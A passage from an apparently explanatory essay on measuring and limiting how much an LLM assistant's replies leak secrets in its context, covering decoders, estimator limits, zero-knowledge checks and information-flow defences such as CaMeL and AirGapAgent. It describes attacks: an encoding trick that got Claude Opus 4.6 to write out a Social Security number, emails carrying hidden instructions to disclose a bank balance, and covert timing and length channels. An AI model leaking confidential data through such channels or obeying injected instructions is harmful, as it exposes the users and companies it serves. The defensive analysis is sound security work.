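For ε = 1%, this is 0.92/I instead of 6.64/I. To guess an evenly balanced yes-or-no secret with 99% accuracy from 20 emails, a supplier would therefore need the emails to reveal at least 0.046 bits each on average. The original formula gives a threshold of 0.33 bits, so a company whose emails revealed 0.1 bits each would wrongly rule out that accuracy. For secrets with very many possible values, such as a whole system prompt, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a separate version from Fano's inequality that doesn't have this problem.

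The experiments also provide weaker support than the slopes suggest. The target in the estimate is whether the attack succeeded, which the researchers determine from the model's reply. When attacks rarely succeed, that label contains little information and the adversary needs many queries. Low success rates may therefore produce some of the inverse relationship, although they wouldn't explain why the fixed attacks behaved differently.

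The comparison between settings is more useful than the absolute numbers. It gives a company a good reason to hide token probabilities and written reasoning from outsiders, whatever the true minimum is.

### The tested prompts and the tested decoder

All these figures depend on which prompts the tester used. A leak rate is an average over those prompts, but an adversary can search for the worst one. Suppose one supplier email in 200 always makes the assistant reveal the reserve price, and the rest never do. A test with 300 randomly chosen emails would have a 22% chance of finding no leaks, and the resulting 1.0% upper limit on the average leak rate would be correct. But a supplier who practised on a copy of the assistant and found one of these emails could use it to get the reserve price every time.

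The Social Security number experiment by Fairoze and colleagues is a real example of this gap. They asked each of two test assistants directly for the number 350 times, and neither revealed any of it. If the requests are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on each assistant's leak rate for direct requests is 0.9%. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out the whole number in plain text in 69 of 70 trials when an attack told it to encode the digits as exclamation marks.

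Testing a random sample can cause the same problem when the secrets are in a model's weights. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that tests on randomly chosen training records tend to underestimate what remains after unlearning, because they don't account for how strongly the model memorised each record.

More trials make a figure more precise for the prompts and decoder tested, but they don't improve the decoder. A million more replies from Claude Opus 4.6 would have narrowed the confidence interval around the score of the decoder that only counted digits, but they wouldn't have shown how much information the meaning of the replies leaked.

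## When a failed attack rules a leak out

Suppose simulated suppliers hold thousands of exchanges with the manufacturer's assistant, and their decoder identifies the reserve price no more often than chance. The attack may have failed because nothing leaks, because the decoder was poor, or because no supplier sent an email that would have made the assistant reveal information about the price. The failed attack puts an upper bound on leakage only if the tester can show that no decoder would have done much better and that the test covered every prompt a supplier could use.

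### The best possible decoder

No decoder can beat the Bayes-optimal one, which always names the likeliest secret given the reply, so that its success rate is the guessing probability V(S | R). Statisticians call its error rate the Bayes risk:

R* = 1 − V(S | R)

A tester who knew the Bayes risk wouldn't need to simulate an attack. But calculating it requires P(r | s) for every reply r and secret s, so testers usually train a decoder on examples and use its error rate as an estimate.

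Cherubin and colleagues showed that this works for a large class of training methods, whose error rates approach the Bayes risk for any system as the number of examples grows. The simplest method counts how often each secret produced the same output in the training examples and picks the most frequent one. If the output is new, it picks the most likely secret overall. The nearest-neighbour method picks the secret that produced the training output most similar to the new one, and a variant takes a vote among several neighbours.

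The researchers tested these methods on artificial systems whose Bayes risk they could calculate exactly. The table shows how many examples each method needed before its error rate came close to the Bayes risk.

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Vote among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
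| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, neighbouring outputs always from opposite secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

Cherubin and colleagues designed the last system to make the neighbour methods fail. It works like an assistant that writes an even number for "yes" and an odd number for "no". Every output reveals the secret, yet at some sample sizes the voting decoder did worse than random guessing. A decoder that checked for even numbers would have needed only a few examples.

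No choice of method avoids this problem. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning assumes that all possible systems are equally likely. Any two training methods then have the same average error on outputs that did not appear in training, even if one of them guesses at random. So no leakage estimator converges fastest for all systems. The researchers' tool, F-BLEAU, therefore runs several estimators and selects the one that converges fastest.

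The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because most of the systems it averages over have no patterns, while a language model's replies have many. A decoder that is itself a language model can exploit them. But the decoder's score can't show that it is nearly optimal, so a tester who believes it is needs a reason based on knowledge of the system. Holtzman and West had a reader match secret words to stories that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under the stronger order to hide them, and the reader was right 25% of the time. A reader told to look for conspicuous absences was right 60% of the time, which is still below the 75% that reversing the first reader's answers would give.

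### What samples alone can show

In *On Formally Bounding Information Leakage by Statistical Estimation*, Boreale and Paolini (2014) proved a related limit for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. If a tester can only run the program and knows little in advance about its outputs, no estimator of leakage does significantly better than trying every input.

Free text adds a further difficulty because two long replies are almost never identical. Suppose one assistant ignores the reserve price when it writes, and so leaks nothing. A second assistant has a hidden table that assigns every possible reply at random to one of the 16 prices, and it uses only the replies assigned to its actual price, so anyone who has the table can learn the whole price. With 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, a tester would never see the same one twice, so the records of the two tests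 would look alike. Any upper bound that the tester calculates from such records alone has to allow for the second assistant, and so can't be lower than the full 4 bits.

A supplier who practises on a copy of the second assistant would fail just as the tester did. The leak matters only if somebody has the table, such as whoever trained the model. A tester can therefore reach a weaker conclusion by assuming that no supplier finds patterns better than the tester's own decoders do. That assumption may be reasonable, but the test doesn't establish it.

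Estimators that ignore unseen replies can be badly wrong. Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025), in *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis*, explain that counting alone tends to overestimate mutual information, and that the standard correction for small samples can overshoot and make a leaky program look safe. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 emails from the assistant, all different. Whatever the emails say, counting gives a leak of 4 bits, the maximum, because each email appears with only one price, and the correction then subtracts 10.8 bits, leaving a meaningless −6.8.

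Lee and colleagues borrow a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once or twice. Their method estimates the number of unseen combinations of secret and output in the same way. On their test programs, its estimates tended to be too high, which is safer for a confidentiality claim than too low. But this is not guaranteed for other systems, and the method helps little when every reply is unique.

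Counting outputs gives an upper bound on the leak when few outputs are possible. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) calculates how many samples this takes and notes that most of them serve to avoid overestimating the leak. A tester who only wants to avoid underestimating it can use fewer. Suppose the assistant could send only one of four stock replies, always after the same delay. A tester sends it the same prompt 10,000 times with each of the 16 prices, takes the highest frequency of each reply under any price, and finds that the four figures add up to 1.05. With 95% confidence, the true sum is at most 0.08 higher. Whatever decoder is used, the chance of guessing the price from one reply to that prompt is therefore at most 1.13/16, or about 7.1%, compared with 6.25% for a blind guess.

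### Limits on measuring mutual information

A theorem about mutual information may seem to settle whether testing can work, but its scope is narrower. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that turns N samples into a lower bound B on the mutual information between two quantities, such as secrets and replies. The method must be right at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. They proved that if N is at least 50, then for every distribution

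B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 0.96. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a million samples give a limit of 32.6 natural units, or 47 bits.

The proof, like the hidden table example, relies on repeated values being rare. N samples from a distribution with several times N² equally likely values rarely include the same value twice, so they look like samples from a distribution with far more values. A method that must never give too high an estimate has to allow for the distribution with fewer values, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant.

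The theorem doesn't cover upper bounds on mutual information, so it doesn't prove that a failed attack is uninformative or that leakage can't be bounded from above. It also has no practical effect on small secrets, because even with 50 samples the limit is 18.5 bits, more than the 13.3 bits in a four-digit PIN.

For large secrets, the limit no longer applies if the tester knows how the secrets were distributed. Suppose a tester generates 300 random 128-bit keys, gives each to a model, and finds that a decoder recovers all 300 from the replies. With 99% confidence, the decoder's error rate is at most 1.5%. Because the tester knows that every key was equally likely, Fano's inequality implies that the replies reveal at least 125 bits. A method that used only the samples could not guarantee more than 24 bits.

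McAllester and Stratos give reason to distrust some software that reports mutual information. They found an error in the published proof that MINE, a neural-network estimator, needs only a moderate number of samples to be accurate. Their alternative subtracts one entropy estimate from another. It can report large values, but the result is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true mutual information.

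### Prompts that nobody tried

Even a perfect decoder can read only the replies it receives. If one prompt in a billion triggers a leak, a million randomly chosen tests will miss it with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%

If one prompt in a billion triggers a leak, a billion random tests would still miss it 37% of the time. An adversary who searches for such a prompt, or who knows something about how the model was trained, may need far fewer attempts.

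Testing one prompt of each kind isn't enough to rule out a leak, because small differences in a request can matter. When Holtzman and West asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a short joke, the reader matched secret words to jokes no better than chance, but it was right 72% of the time when they asked for a joke of three or four paragraphs. A tester who tried only short jokes would have marked the whole category as safe.

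### Calculating the leak by substituting secrets

A tester doesn't need a trained decoder if the list of possible secrets is finite and the model's token probabilities are available. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take a reply r that the assistant gave to a particular email.
2. Put each candidate secret into the context in turn, and have the model score r instead of writing a new reply. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in r gives P(r | s).
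3. Apply Bayes' rule to find the probability of each secret given the reply:

P(s | r) = P(s) P(r | s) / Σₜ P(t) P(r | t)

For example, suppose an answer is twice as likely when the company is short of cash as when it isn't. A supplier who thought there was a 10% chance of a shortage should raise that to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, after seeing the answer.

These are the probabilities that the Bayes-optimal decoder would use, so no decoder could extract more information from the same text. Each reply must be scored 16 times for the reserve price and 10,000 times for a four-digit PIN, but each scoring takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

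The tester can extend this from one reply to all possible replies to the same email without listing them. The guessing probability V(S | R) is the average, over the replies the assistant might give, of the largest P(s | r). Suppose a tester draws 3,000 replies, each under a randomly chosen price, and the average of the largest P(s | r) is 8%. With 95% confidence, the true figure is at most 10.1%, which is below the manufacturer's limit of 1 in 8. This rules out a larger leak through that email's reply, whatever decoder a supplier uses. Failed attacks alone could not do this, however many there were. The method would also detect the hidden table, because the scoring would show that each reply was possible under only one price.

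Judging the leak from a single reply takes more care. Soares and colleagues discuss a secret with three possible values, one with a probability of 7/8 and two with 1/16 each. An output rules out the most likely value and leaves the other two equally likely. The adversary's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, and the chance that its best guess is right falls from 88% to 50%. A monitor that compared these figures before and after the output would report a negative leak, even though the adversary has learned a great deal. Soares and colleagues recommend judging the adversary's old guess by the new probabilities. The old guess now has no chance of being right and the new one has a 50% chance, so the leak is positive.

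### What the calculation leaves out

The result applies only to the emails the tester tried. The tester can score a supplier's strategy for choosing 20 emails in the same way, but there are too many strategies to score them all. The calculation also covers only the text, so it would miss a delay caused by checking the bank balance.

Many assessors can't do this calculation. Fairoze and colleagues observe that the leading commercial models give users only text. Without token probabilities, an assessor would have to estimate P(r | s) by sampling replies until the same long one recurred. Assessors can't substitute a similar open model, because different models leave different traces of the same secret.

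It is also difficult to calculate the probability of a final reply when the model reasons in writing first, because that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to the reply, which is too many to add up. A tester who has access to the reasoning can score it together with the reply. This gives a valid upper bound, since someone who sees only the reply can't learn more on average than someone who sees both. But the bound will be useless if the reasoning mentions the reserve price.

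The list of candidates may not exist either. A reserve price is a single number in the assistant's context, but a company can be short of cash in many ways, each of which would put different invoices and messages there. The tester has to decide how likely each of these contexts is and average over them. Fairoze and colleagues leave free-text secrets for future work because their method, too, assumes a finite set of values.

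The probabilities also have to match the sampling settings in actual use. Many systems apply a cut-off so that they never pick very unlikely tokens. If a word falls just below the cut-off under one price and just above it under another, its appearance rules out the first price, even though the word's probabilities before the cut-off barely differ.

### Simulation in the cryptographic sense

Cryptographers can cover every prompt and every decoder at once with a proof technique that is also called simulation. Adversary simulation has a tester play the attacker against a system that has the secret, whereas the cryptographic proof uses a program, called the simulator, that imitates the system without having the secret. The simulator must produce everything the adversary would see. If no efficient test can distinguish its output from the real system's, the adversary has learned nothing useful,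 because it could have run the simulator itself.

Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without revealing which is red. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right only half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would have a probability of about one in a million. But the friend knew each answer before Anna gave it and could have written the conversation himself, so he learns only that the colours differ. Cryptographers call this kind of procedure zero-knowledge.

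The proof covers adversaries that nobody has thought of, because the simulator must work against every efficient strategy. It can also account for permitted disclosures. If a supplier may learn whether the company accepts a bid, the simulator receives that answer too, and the proof shows that the supplier learns nothing more.

For the manufacturer's assistant, the obvious simulator is a copy of the assistant without the two secrets. Someone would have to prove that the copy's emails are indistinguishable from the real ones, whatever the supplier writes. Cryptographers can prove this for their own protocols because they design each message to make the proof possible, often by masking a value with a fresh random number. Nobody designed how a language model's replies depend on the secret, and nobody knows how to calculate from the weights how much changing the secret can change the replies across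 all prompts.

For several models, no simulator that lacks the secret could imitate the replies. A decoder can't guess the secret better than chance from such a simulator's text, but the decoders that Fairoze and colleagues trained guessed secrets far better than chance from the real models' replies.

### What zero-knowledge checks offer

Work on zero-knowledge checking of AI outputs has a different purpose. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) asks whether someone can check that an output is correct without seeing the confidential data behind it. In one example, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is sound but shouldn't see the records.

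Chiesa and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to check a claim reliably while keeping the secret behind it private if the check depends on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes every test. A dishonest company could pick a random molecule and pretend that it had passed. The only way to catch this is to ask the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A check that reliably catches cheats therefore also reveals an honest company's molecule. The proof models the test results as random, so it doesn't rule out a private check in every particular case.

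The problem disappears if the physician or laboratory digitally signs each answer. The company can then prove that it holds properly signed results for some molecule without revealing which one. The employer or buyer has to trust the signer, who still sees the confidential data. The method's only other assumption is that certain standard hash functions are collision-resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find two inputs that give the same output.

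None of this reduces what the output itself reveals. The manufacturer could use such a proof to show that it rejected a bid for exceeding a reserve price fixed in advance, and the supplier would learn nothing else from the proof. But if the assistant's email hints at the price, proving that the assistant wrote the email correctly does not remove the hint.

Zero-knowledge proofs can help with another part of the manufacturer's claim, that the assistant answering suppliers is the version that passed the tests. Chiesa and colleagues cite earlier systems that prove that a neural network, in some cases a large language model, computed a given output. The manufacturer could use such a system to show an auditor that the version is the same, without disclosing the assistant's context.

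### The comparison with ciphers

People trust ciphers because attacks on them have failed, so it may seem unfair to demand more from language models. Nobody has proved that AES, which the US government adopted as a standard cipher in 2001, is secure. People trust it largely because skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed.

Everyone who has attacked AES has attacked the same public design, so each failed attack adds to the evidence from earlier ones. Researchers also attack weakened versions with fewer rounds of scrambling, which indicates how much security margin the full cipher has. They treat even a very small advantage over chance as a flaw worth publishing, whereas many tests of language models count only an explicit disclosure.

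Companies replace their models every few months, and even thorough tests of one model may not apply to its successor. Holtzman and West detected no leak in stories written by Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For a later Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the reader correctly matched 84% of the stories.

Many cryptographic schemes also come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could solve some well-studied problem. The protocol by Chiesa and colleagues, for example, uses a collision-resistant hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. Breaking the protocol would require finding such a pair or cheating with the signatures, so every failed attempt to find a pair is evidence for the protocol, including attempts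 by people who didn't know about it. No reduction connects the confidentiality of an assistant's emails to a problem that anyone has studied.

A failed attack on a language model is also more surprising than one on a cipher. Cryptographers design a cipher to resist attack by making its output look random whatever the message, while developers train a language model to let its context influence what it writes. When an attack on the model fails, a poor decoder is therefore often a likelier explanation than the absence of a leak.

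A company could make its evidence more like the evidence that ciphers are secure by running an open-weight model, keeping the same version for years, publishing everything in its context except the secrets, and paying outsiders who can guess the secrets better than chance. It would also have the token probabilities needed for the substitution calculation. But it would have to do without newer models, and suppliers could study the assistant as closely as the company does.

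## Limiting what the model sees and what it can send

The manufacturer can't calculate how the secrets would affect its assistant's replies to every email a supplier might write. But it can restrict what the assistant may send, or keep the secrets out of the assistant's context. Ordinary software outside the model enforces both restrictions, so the upper bounds they give on leakage hold whatever the model does internally.

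### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program's owner wants the data and may have written the program to leak it. The customer can see wrong results and complain, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

Lampson listed ways the data could escape even if the program had no direct access to anything it shouldn't. The program could store the data until its owner next used the program. It could encode the data in the customer's bill, which the owner also receives. It could also slow the computer down in a pattern that another program detects. He called this a covert channel, because the computer's speed isn't meant to carry information. Other activity makes the signal noisy, but a suitable code can get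 a message through as long as the program has any effect on the speed.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call any other program is rarely useful. Lampson instead proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, while the operating system held the program to a fixed pace. Where this is too inefficient, he suggested limiting how much each channel can carry. A bill in a fixed format can carry only a few bits, or a few tens of bits.

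US government standards later required this kind of analysis for high-security systems. A guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a government series on computer security, advises vendors on how to find covert channels and determine their capacity.

### Counting the possible outputs

Suppose software between the assistant and the supplier passes on only one of m possible replies, always after the same delay. No probability P(r | s) can exceed 1, so

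V(S | R) = Σᵣ maxₛ P(s) P(r | s) ≤ Σᵣ maxₛ P(s) = m × V(S)

The reply therefore multiplies the guessing probability by at most m, so it leaks at most log₂ m bits. This bound holds for every prompt and every decoder. It also holds if the supplier starts with better information about the price, although V(S) is then higher.

If the supplier asks k questions, there are mᵏ possible sequences of replies, so mᵏ replaces m in the formula. The limit still holds if the supplier chooses each question after seeing the last reply, because the number of possible sequences stays the same. The table shows the highest guessing probability the formula allows for three secrets.

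| What the supplier receives | Possible outcomes | Reserve price (1 in 16 before) | Cash shortage (90% before) | Random 128-bit key (2⁻¹²⁸ before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 2 in 16 | No limit | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| One of four stock replies | 4 | 4 in 16 | No limit | 2⁻¹²⁶ |
| Four yes/no answers | 16 | No limit | No limit | 2⁻¹²⁴ |
| Twenty yes/no answers | About 1 million | No limit | No limit | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ |
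| One email of 300 tokens | About 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The supplier can find the reserve price from four yes/no answers by halving the remaining range with each question. A company that relied on this bound alone could give only one yes/no answer in total, across all its suppliers, to stay within its limit of 1 in 8.

The bound is an average over the possible replies. If a supplier asks whether the reserve price is exactly 42 euros, a "yes" reveals it completely, but the chance of a "yes" is only 1 in 16. Averaged over both answers, the supplier guesses correctly 2 times in 16. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) gives a stricter measure that also covers the worst single output.

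Similar limits apply to other measures. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program with m possible outputs can leak at most log₂ m bits of mutual information. If no action can lose a supplier money, the output can increase its expected gain by at most a factor of m. This follows from what *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls the "miracle" theorem.

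Counting outputs can't keep the cash shortage secret, because a single "yes" may reveal it. The company also has to control what the answer may depend on.

### Models that may only answer yes or no

Some organisations need answers to questions about data they aren't allowed to see. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the data to a language model in a sealed system, called a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model keeps no record between uses, so one party's data can't affect a later answer to someone else.

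In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, and the system releases only "YES" or "NO". In another, research groups submit their current projects and learn only whether they are competing with each other. Cryptographers can already compute well-defined functions of private data while revealing only the result, but their methods become impractical for questions like these, which are hard to write as a formula.

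Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, and that the model may be wrong. They had Gemini-1.5-Flash check whether colourings of 1,000 random graphs were valid, and it was right only 35% of the time. The colourings it labelled valid usually were, but it identified only 14% of the valid ones. That model is from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Wrong answers don't weaken the output bound, which holds for any model.

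*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents an auditor of this kind for private source code. It was designed to run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the program running there, so both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on. The auditor reads the code through a limited set of tools, and a filter limits its replies to the outside party to "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

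If each reply is one of four options, it carries at most 2 bits, so a budget of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits. That would amply protect a random 256-bit key, since 176 bits would remain unknown. But it wouldn't protect a 16-character code like the one in the NEVAN tests, which has about 95 bits of uncertainty. A thief who learned 80 of them would have about a 1 in 39,000 chance of guessing the code. The budget also covers only one session. Four sessions would allow 320 bits, enough for the whole key, so the owner needs one budget that covers all sessions and all parties who might share answers.

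Rowstron tested the auditor on the public code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. A second model turned broad questions, such as whether the code did what the paper described, into series of true-or-false questions, using between 23 and 54 per paper. Seven audits took more than 40 questions, and the longest could have leaked up to 108 bits.

The system judged that the code fully matched its paper in 18 of the 21 cases. When Rowstron paired each set of code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly found that none of the 21 pairs matched. Its answers to questions about the quality of the code were less consistent, and 18 of the 63 changed between the two runs although the code was the same.

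These tests measured whether the verdicts were right, not whether a hostile questioner could extract secrets. The computer lacked the protected hardware, so Rowstron simulated it. The auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which runs on Google's servers, so Google received the code the auditor read. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon don't offer protected hardware through the interfaces to their models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. For now, an auditor that keeps the data from everyone has to run an open model on its own protected hardware.

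### Verdicts for treaties

Governments might want similar checks for an international agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that one country write a classifier that another must run on everything its AI models receive and produce. The classifier sends back only "permitted" or "not permitted". The second country can check that nothing else gets out, but it can't see the classifier's rules, because it could use them to avoid detection.

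One-bit verdicts on a million conversations could carry a million bits in total. If the software shut down after ten "not permitted" verdicts, there would be about 3 × 10⁵³ possible patterns, so the verdicts could carry about 178 bits. A single verdict for the whole batch would carry one bit, but inspectors wouldn't know which conversation to examine. Scher and Thiergart consider human review essential because the classifier will make mistakes, and they suggest an isolated multinational committee. Its members would have to read the flagged conversations, and a bound on the classifier's verdicts doesn't cover what they would learn.

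If the rules are hidden, the second country also can't tell what a verdict is about. The classifier could respond "not permitted" whenever a laboratory used a particular training technique, even one the treaty allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses the same problem with secret tests of a country's models. It suggests that the approved program could let a test run the model but not read individual weights. This would prevent some questions, but a single bit about how the model behaves may still be very valuable.

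The hardware may also fail to contain the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the protected-computing and related security features of Intel and AMD processors. Many of these may be fixable, but a rival country's engineers may know of others.

### Channels that the count leaves out

The output bound for a yes/no answer holds only if the adversary can observe nothing else. The most obvious other thing to observe is the response time. In one of Rowstron's tests, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer. If the adversary can measure times in that range to the nearest second, the answer and its timing together have 222 possible outcomes and can carry up to 7.8 bits.

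Rowstron suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, but didn't implement it. The prototype instead relies on random network delays, which make the timing harder to read but don't limit how much it can leak, because a questioner who can repeat a question can average them out. With a fixed response time, the software must also send something when the model hasn't finished. It could send "unsure", which is already one of the four replies, whereas staying silent would add a fifth outcome.

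Length can leak information in the same way. If the manufacturer's emails can be from 1 to 256 words long, their length alone can carry 8 bits, twice the uncertainty in the reserve price. Replacing confidential passages with black bars of the same size would not prevent this leak.

Audit records can leak information too. Rowstron's auditor keeps a full log of what it read and how it reasoned, encrypted so that only the code's owner can open it. The questioner also gets a copy, which the owner can unlock later if there is a dispute. Encryption normally doesn't hide a file's size, and this log grows with the amount of code the auditor read. The 80-bit limit covers only the verdicts, so the owner would have to pad every log to the same size so that its length reveals nothing. The limit would no longer hold if the owner unlocked a log in court.

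The bound includes the choice of verdict, but that choice still needs separate attention. A filter that permits only "true" and "false" will pass an answer to "Is the first digit of the password above 4?" as readily as an answer to a legitimate question. Rowstron mentions that the system could require the owner to approve each question. This would stop the obvious attempts, but an owner who approves "Is this code of good quality?" can't rule out that the model's answer also depends on a password in one of the files.

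### Keeping secrets out of the context

The simplest way to stop an answer from depending on a secret is not to give the secret to the model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists system prompt leakage among its ten main risks for language-model applications in 2025. It advises developers not to put passwords or keys in system prompts or rely on the prompt to control access. The NEVAN results support this advice.

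The holiday-rental assistant, for example, doesn't need the door code. Ordinary software can check whether a guest has booked and send the code by text message. Because the assistant never receives the code, it can't reveal it, whatever a stranger asks. It can still tell the stranger how to book.

Many tasks require some private data, and it may not be clear in advance which data they need. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first sees the task and all of the user's data, and selects only the data the task requires. The second receives this selection and talks to the outside party. If a restaurant's booking system invents an emergency and asks for the user's medical history, the second model doesn't have it, and the first model never sees the restaurant's message.

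The researchers attacked an ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra with a single message that invented a new context. The share of private data it protected fell from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack.

The remaining 3% matters because the first model is a language model, and its selection may depend on information it leaves out. If it included the company's standard request for late payment only when cash was short, including the request would reveal the shortage. The guarantee is stronger when a fixed rule, such as "the order, the delivery address and the supplier's earlier emails", determines which data to include.

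Removing a secret isn't enough if it can be inferred from other data, as it could from a user's purchases in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The manufacturer would have to remove overdue invoices and messages about postponed purchases, as well as the bank balance. It can check whether it has removed enough without testing the model, by estimating how well someone could predict the shortage from the remaining documents. A reply written only from these documents can't reveal more about the shortage than they do.

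### Following information through a program

An assistant that does several jobs may need the bank balance for one and the supplier's emails for another. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and uses software to track where it may go. In the standard model, described in lecture slides from Purdue University, a result computed from two pieces of data gets a label that reflects both. If the labels list who may read each piece, the combined label lists only the people on both.

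Language models make this tracking crude. Any part of the context can affect any word of a reply, so the software has to treat the whole reply as if it contained everything in the context. After one confidential document enters the context, the software would have to treat every later reply as confidential. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by separating the model that plans a task from the data it works on. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

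Suppose a manager at the manufacturer asks such a system to answer a supplier's latest email about delivery. In a design like CaMeL's, the request would go through five steps.

1. A planning model reads the manager's instruction and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the order number, looks up the delivery date, drafts a reply and sends it.
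2. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the data. The supplier may read its own email and the delivery date, while only finance staff may read the bank balance.
3. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts the order number from the email. The email also contains a hidden instruction to include the bank balance in the reply. The second model can't look up the balance, and the planning model never sees the instruction.
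4. The second model drafts a reply from the email and the delivery date. The supplier may read both, so the software adds the supplier to the draft's list of readers.
5. The software checks that the recipient is on this list and sends the reply.

If the program had also given the second model the bank balance, perhaps to suggest a payment date, only finance staff would be on the draft's list. The software would then block the draft from being sent to the supplier, even if the text contained nothing about money. The method can stop inference leaks as well as disclosures because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the secret in the text.

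### The non-interference guarantee

The strongest guarantee that information-flow control can give is non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that changing the secret doesn't change anything the adversary can observe. For a system that makes random choices, every possible output r must have the same probability for any two secrets s and s′ and any sequence of inputs p from the adversary:

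P(r | p, s) = P(r | p, s′)

The proof compares two runs that differ only in the secret and use the same random numbers. Every step whose result the supplier may read uses only data that the supplier may read. If those data are the same in both runs, so is the result. This applies to each step in turn, so the final emails are also the same.

No decoder can then do better than a blind guess. The chance of guessing the reserve price correctly stays at 1 in 16, and every test for the cash shortage has an advantage of zero. Unlike the bound from counting outputs, this bound doesn't weaken as suppliers send more emails.

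The proof fails if the software tracks only direct copying. The Purdue slides give the example "if x = 1 then y := 1". If y starts at 0, its final value shows whether x was 1, although the program never copied x. Similarly, a program might send a supplier a request for more time to pay only if the bank balance is below 50,000 euros. The request contains nothing confidential, but sending it reveals that the balance is below that amount. The software must therefore restrict everything the program does as a result of checking the balance. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks such conditions.

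Blocking a message can also leak information. If the program checks the bank balance only when a payment is overdue, and the software then blocks the reply, the supplier may infer from the missing reply that the payment is overdue. Error messages and delays can leak information in the same way, and Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't close every such channel. A company can close some of these channels by deciding what data a task may use before the task starts, and by sending all replies at fixed times.

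Labels also have to be correct. Non-interference protects only data marked as confidential. If the delivery schedule were marked as open to suppliers but changed whenever the company ran short of cash, suppliers could still infer the shortage from the schedule.

These restrictions make assistants somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that includes attacks through hidden instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while the same model without protection completed 84%. A planning model that never reads an email can't carry out an instruction such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps depend on what the email says. Companies that mostly make such requests would lose more than the seven percentage points lost on AgentDojo.

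### Exceptions that a person approves

Sometimes a confidential fact has to affect a message. The manufacturer's bank needs to know about the cash shortage before it can grant a loan, and a counteroffer to a supplier depends on the reserve price. Strict non-interference would forbid both messages, so someone has to authorise an exception, which computer scientists call declassification.

A manager can easily check that a loan application is going to the right bank and contains the right figures. An email that a model wrote with the reserve price in its context is much harder to check, because text that looks harmless may still help a supplier with a trained decoder infer the price. Frequent approval requests add to the risk, since people tend to stop reading them carefully.

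A safer procedure is to have the manager choose from a short list, such as accepting an offer, rejecting it, or proposing one of four fixed prices. A model that has never seen the reserve price then writes the email conveying that choice. The manager's decision may depend on the reserve price in any way, but it has only six possible values. If the system sends every reply at a fixed time, the bound from counting outputs applies again, and one decision raises the supplier's chance of guessing the reserve price to at most 6 in 16.

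That is still above the manufacturer's limit of 1 in 8. The claim excludes formal bids. For everything else, the company could stay within its limit only by allowing a single choice between two options or by showing that the manager's decisions reveal less than the bound permits.

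## Adding randomness so that answers barely depend on the secret

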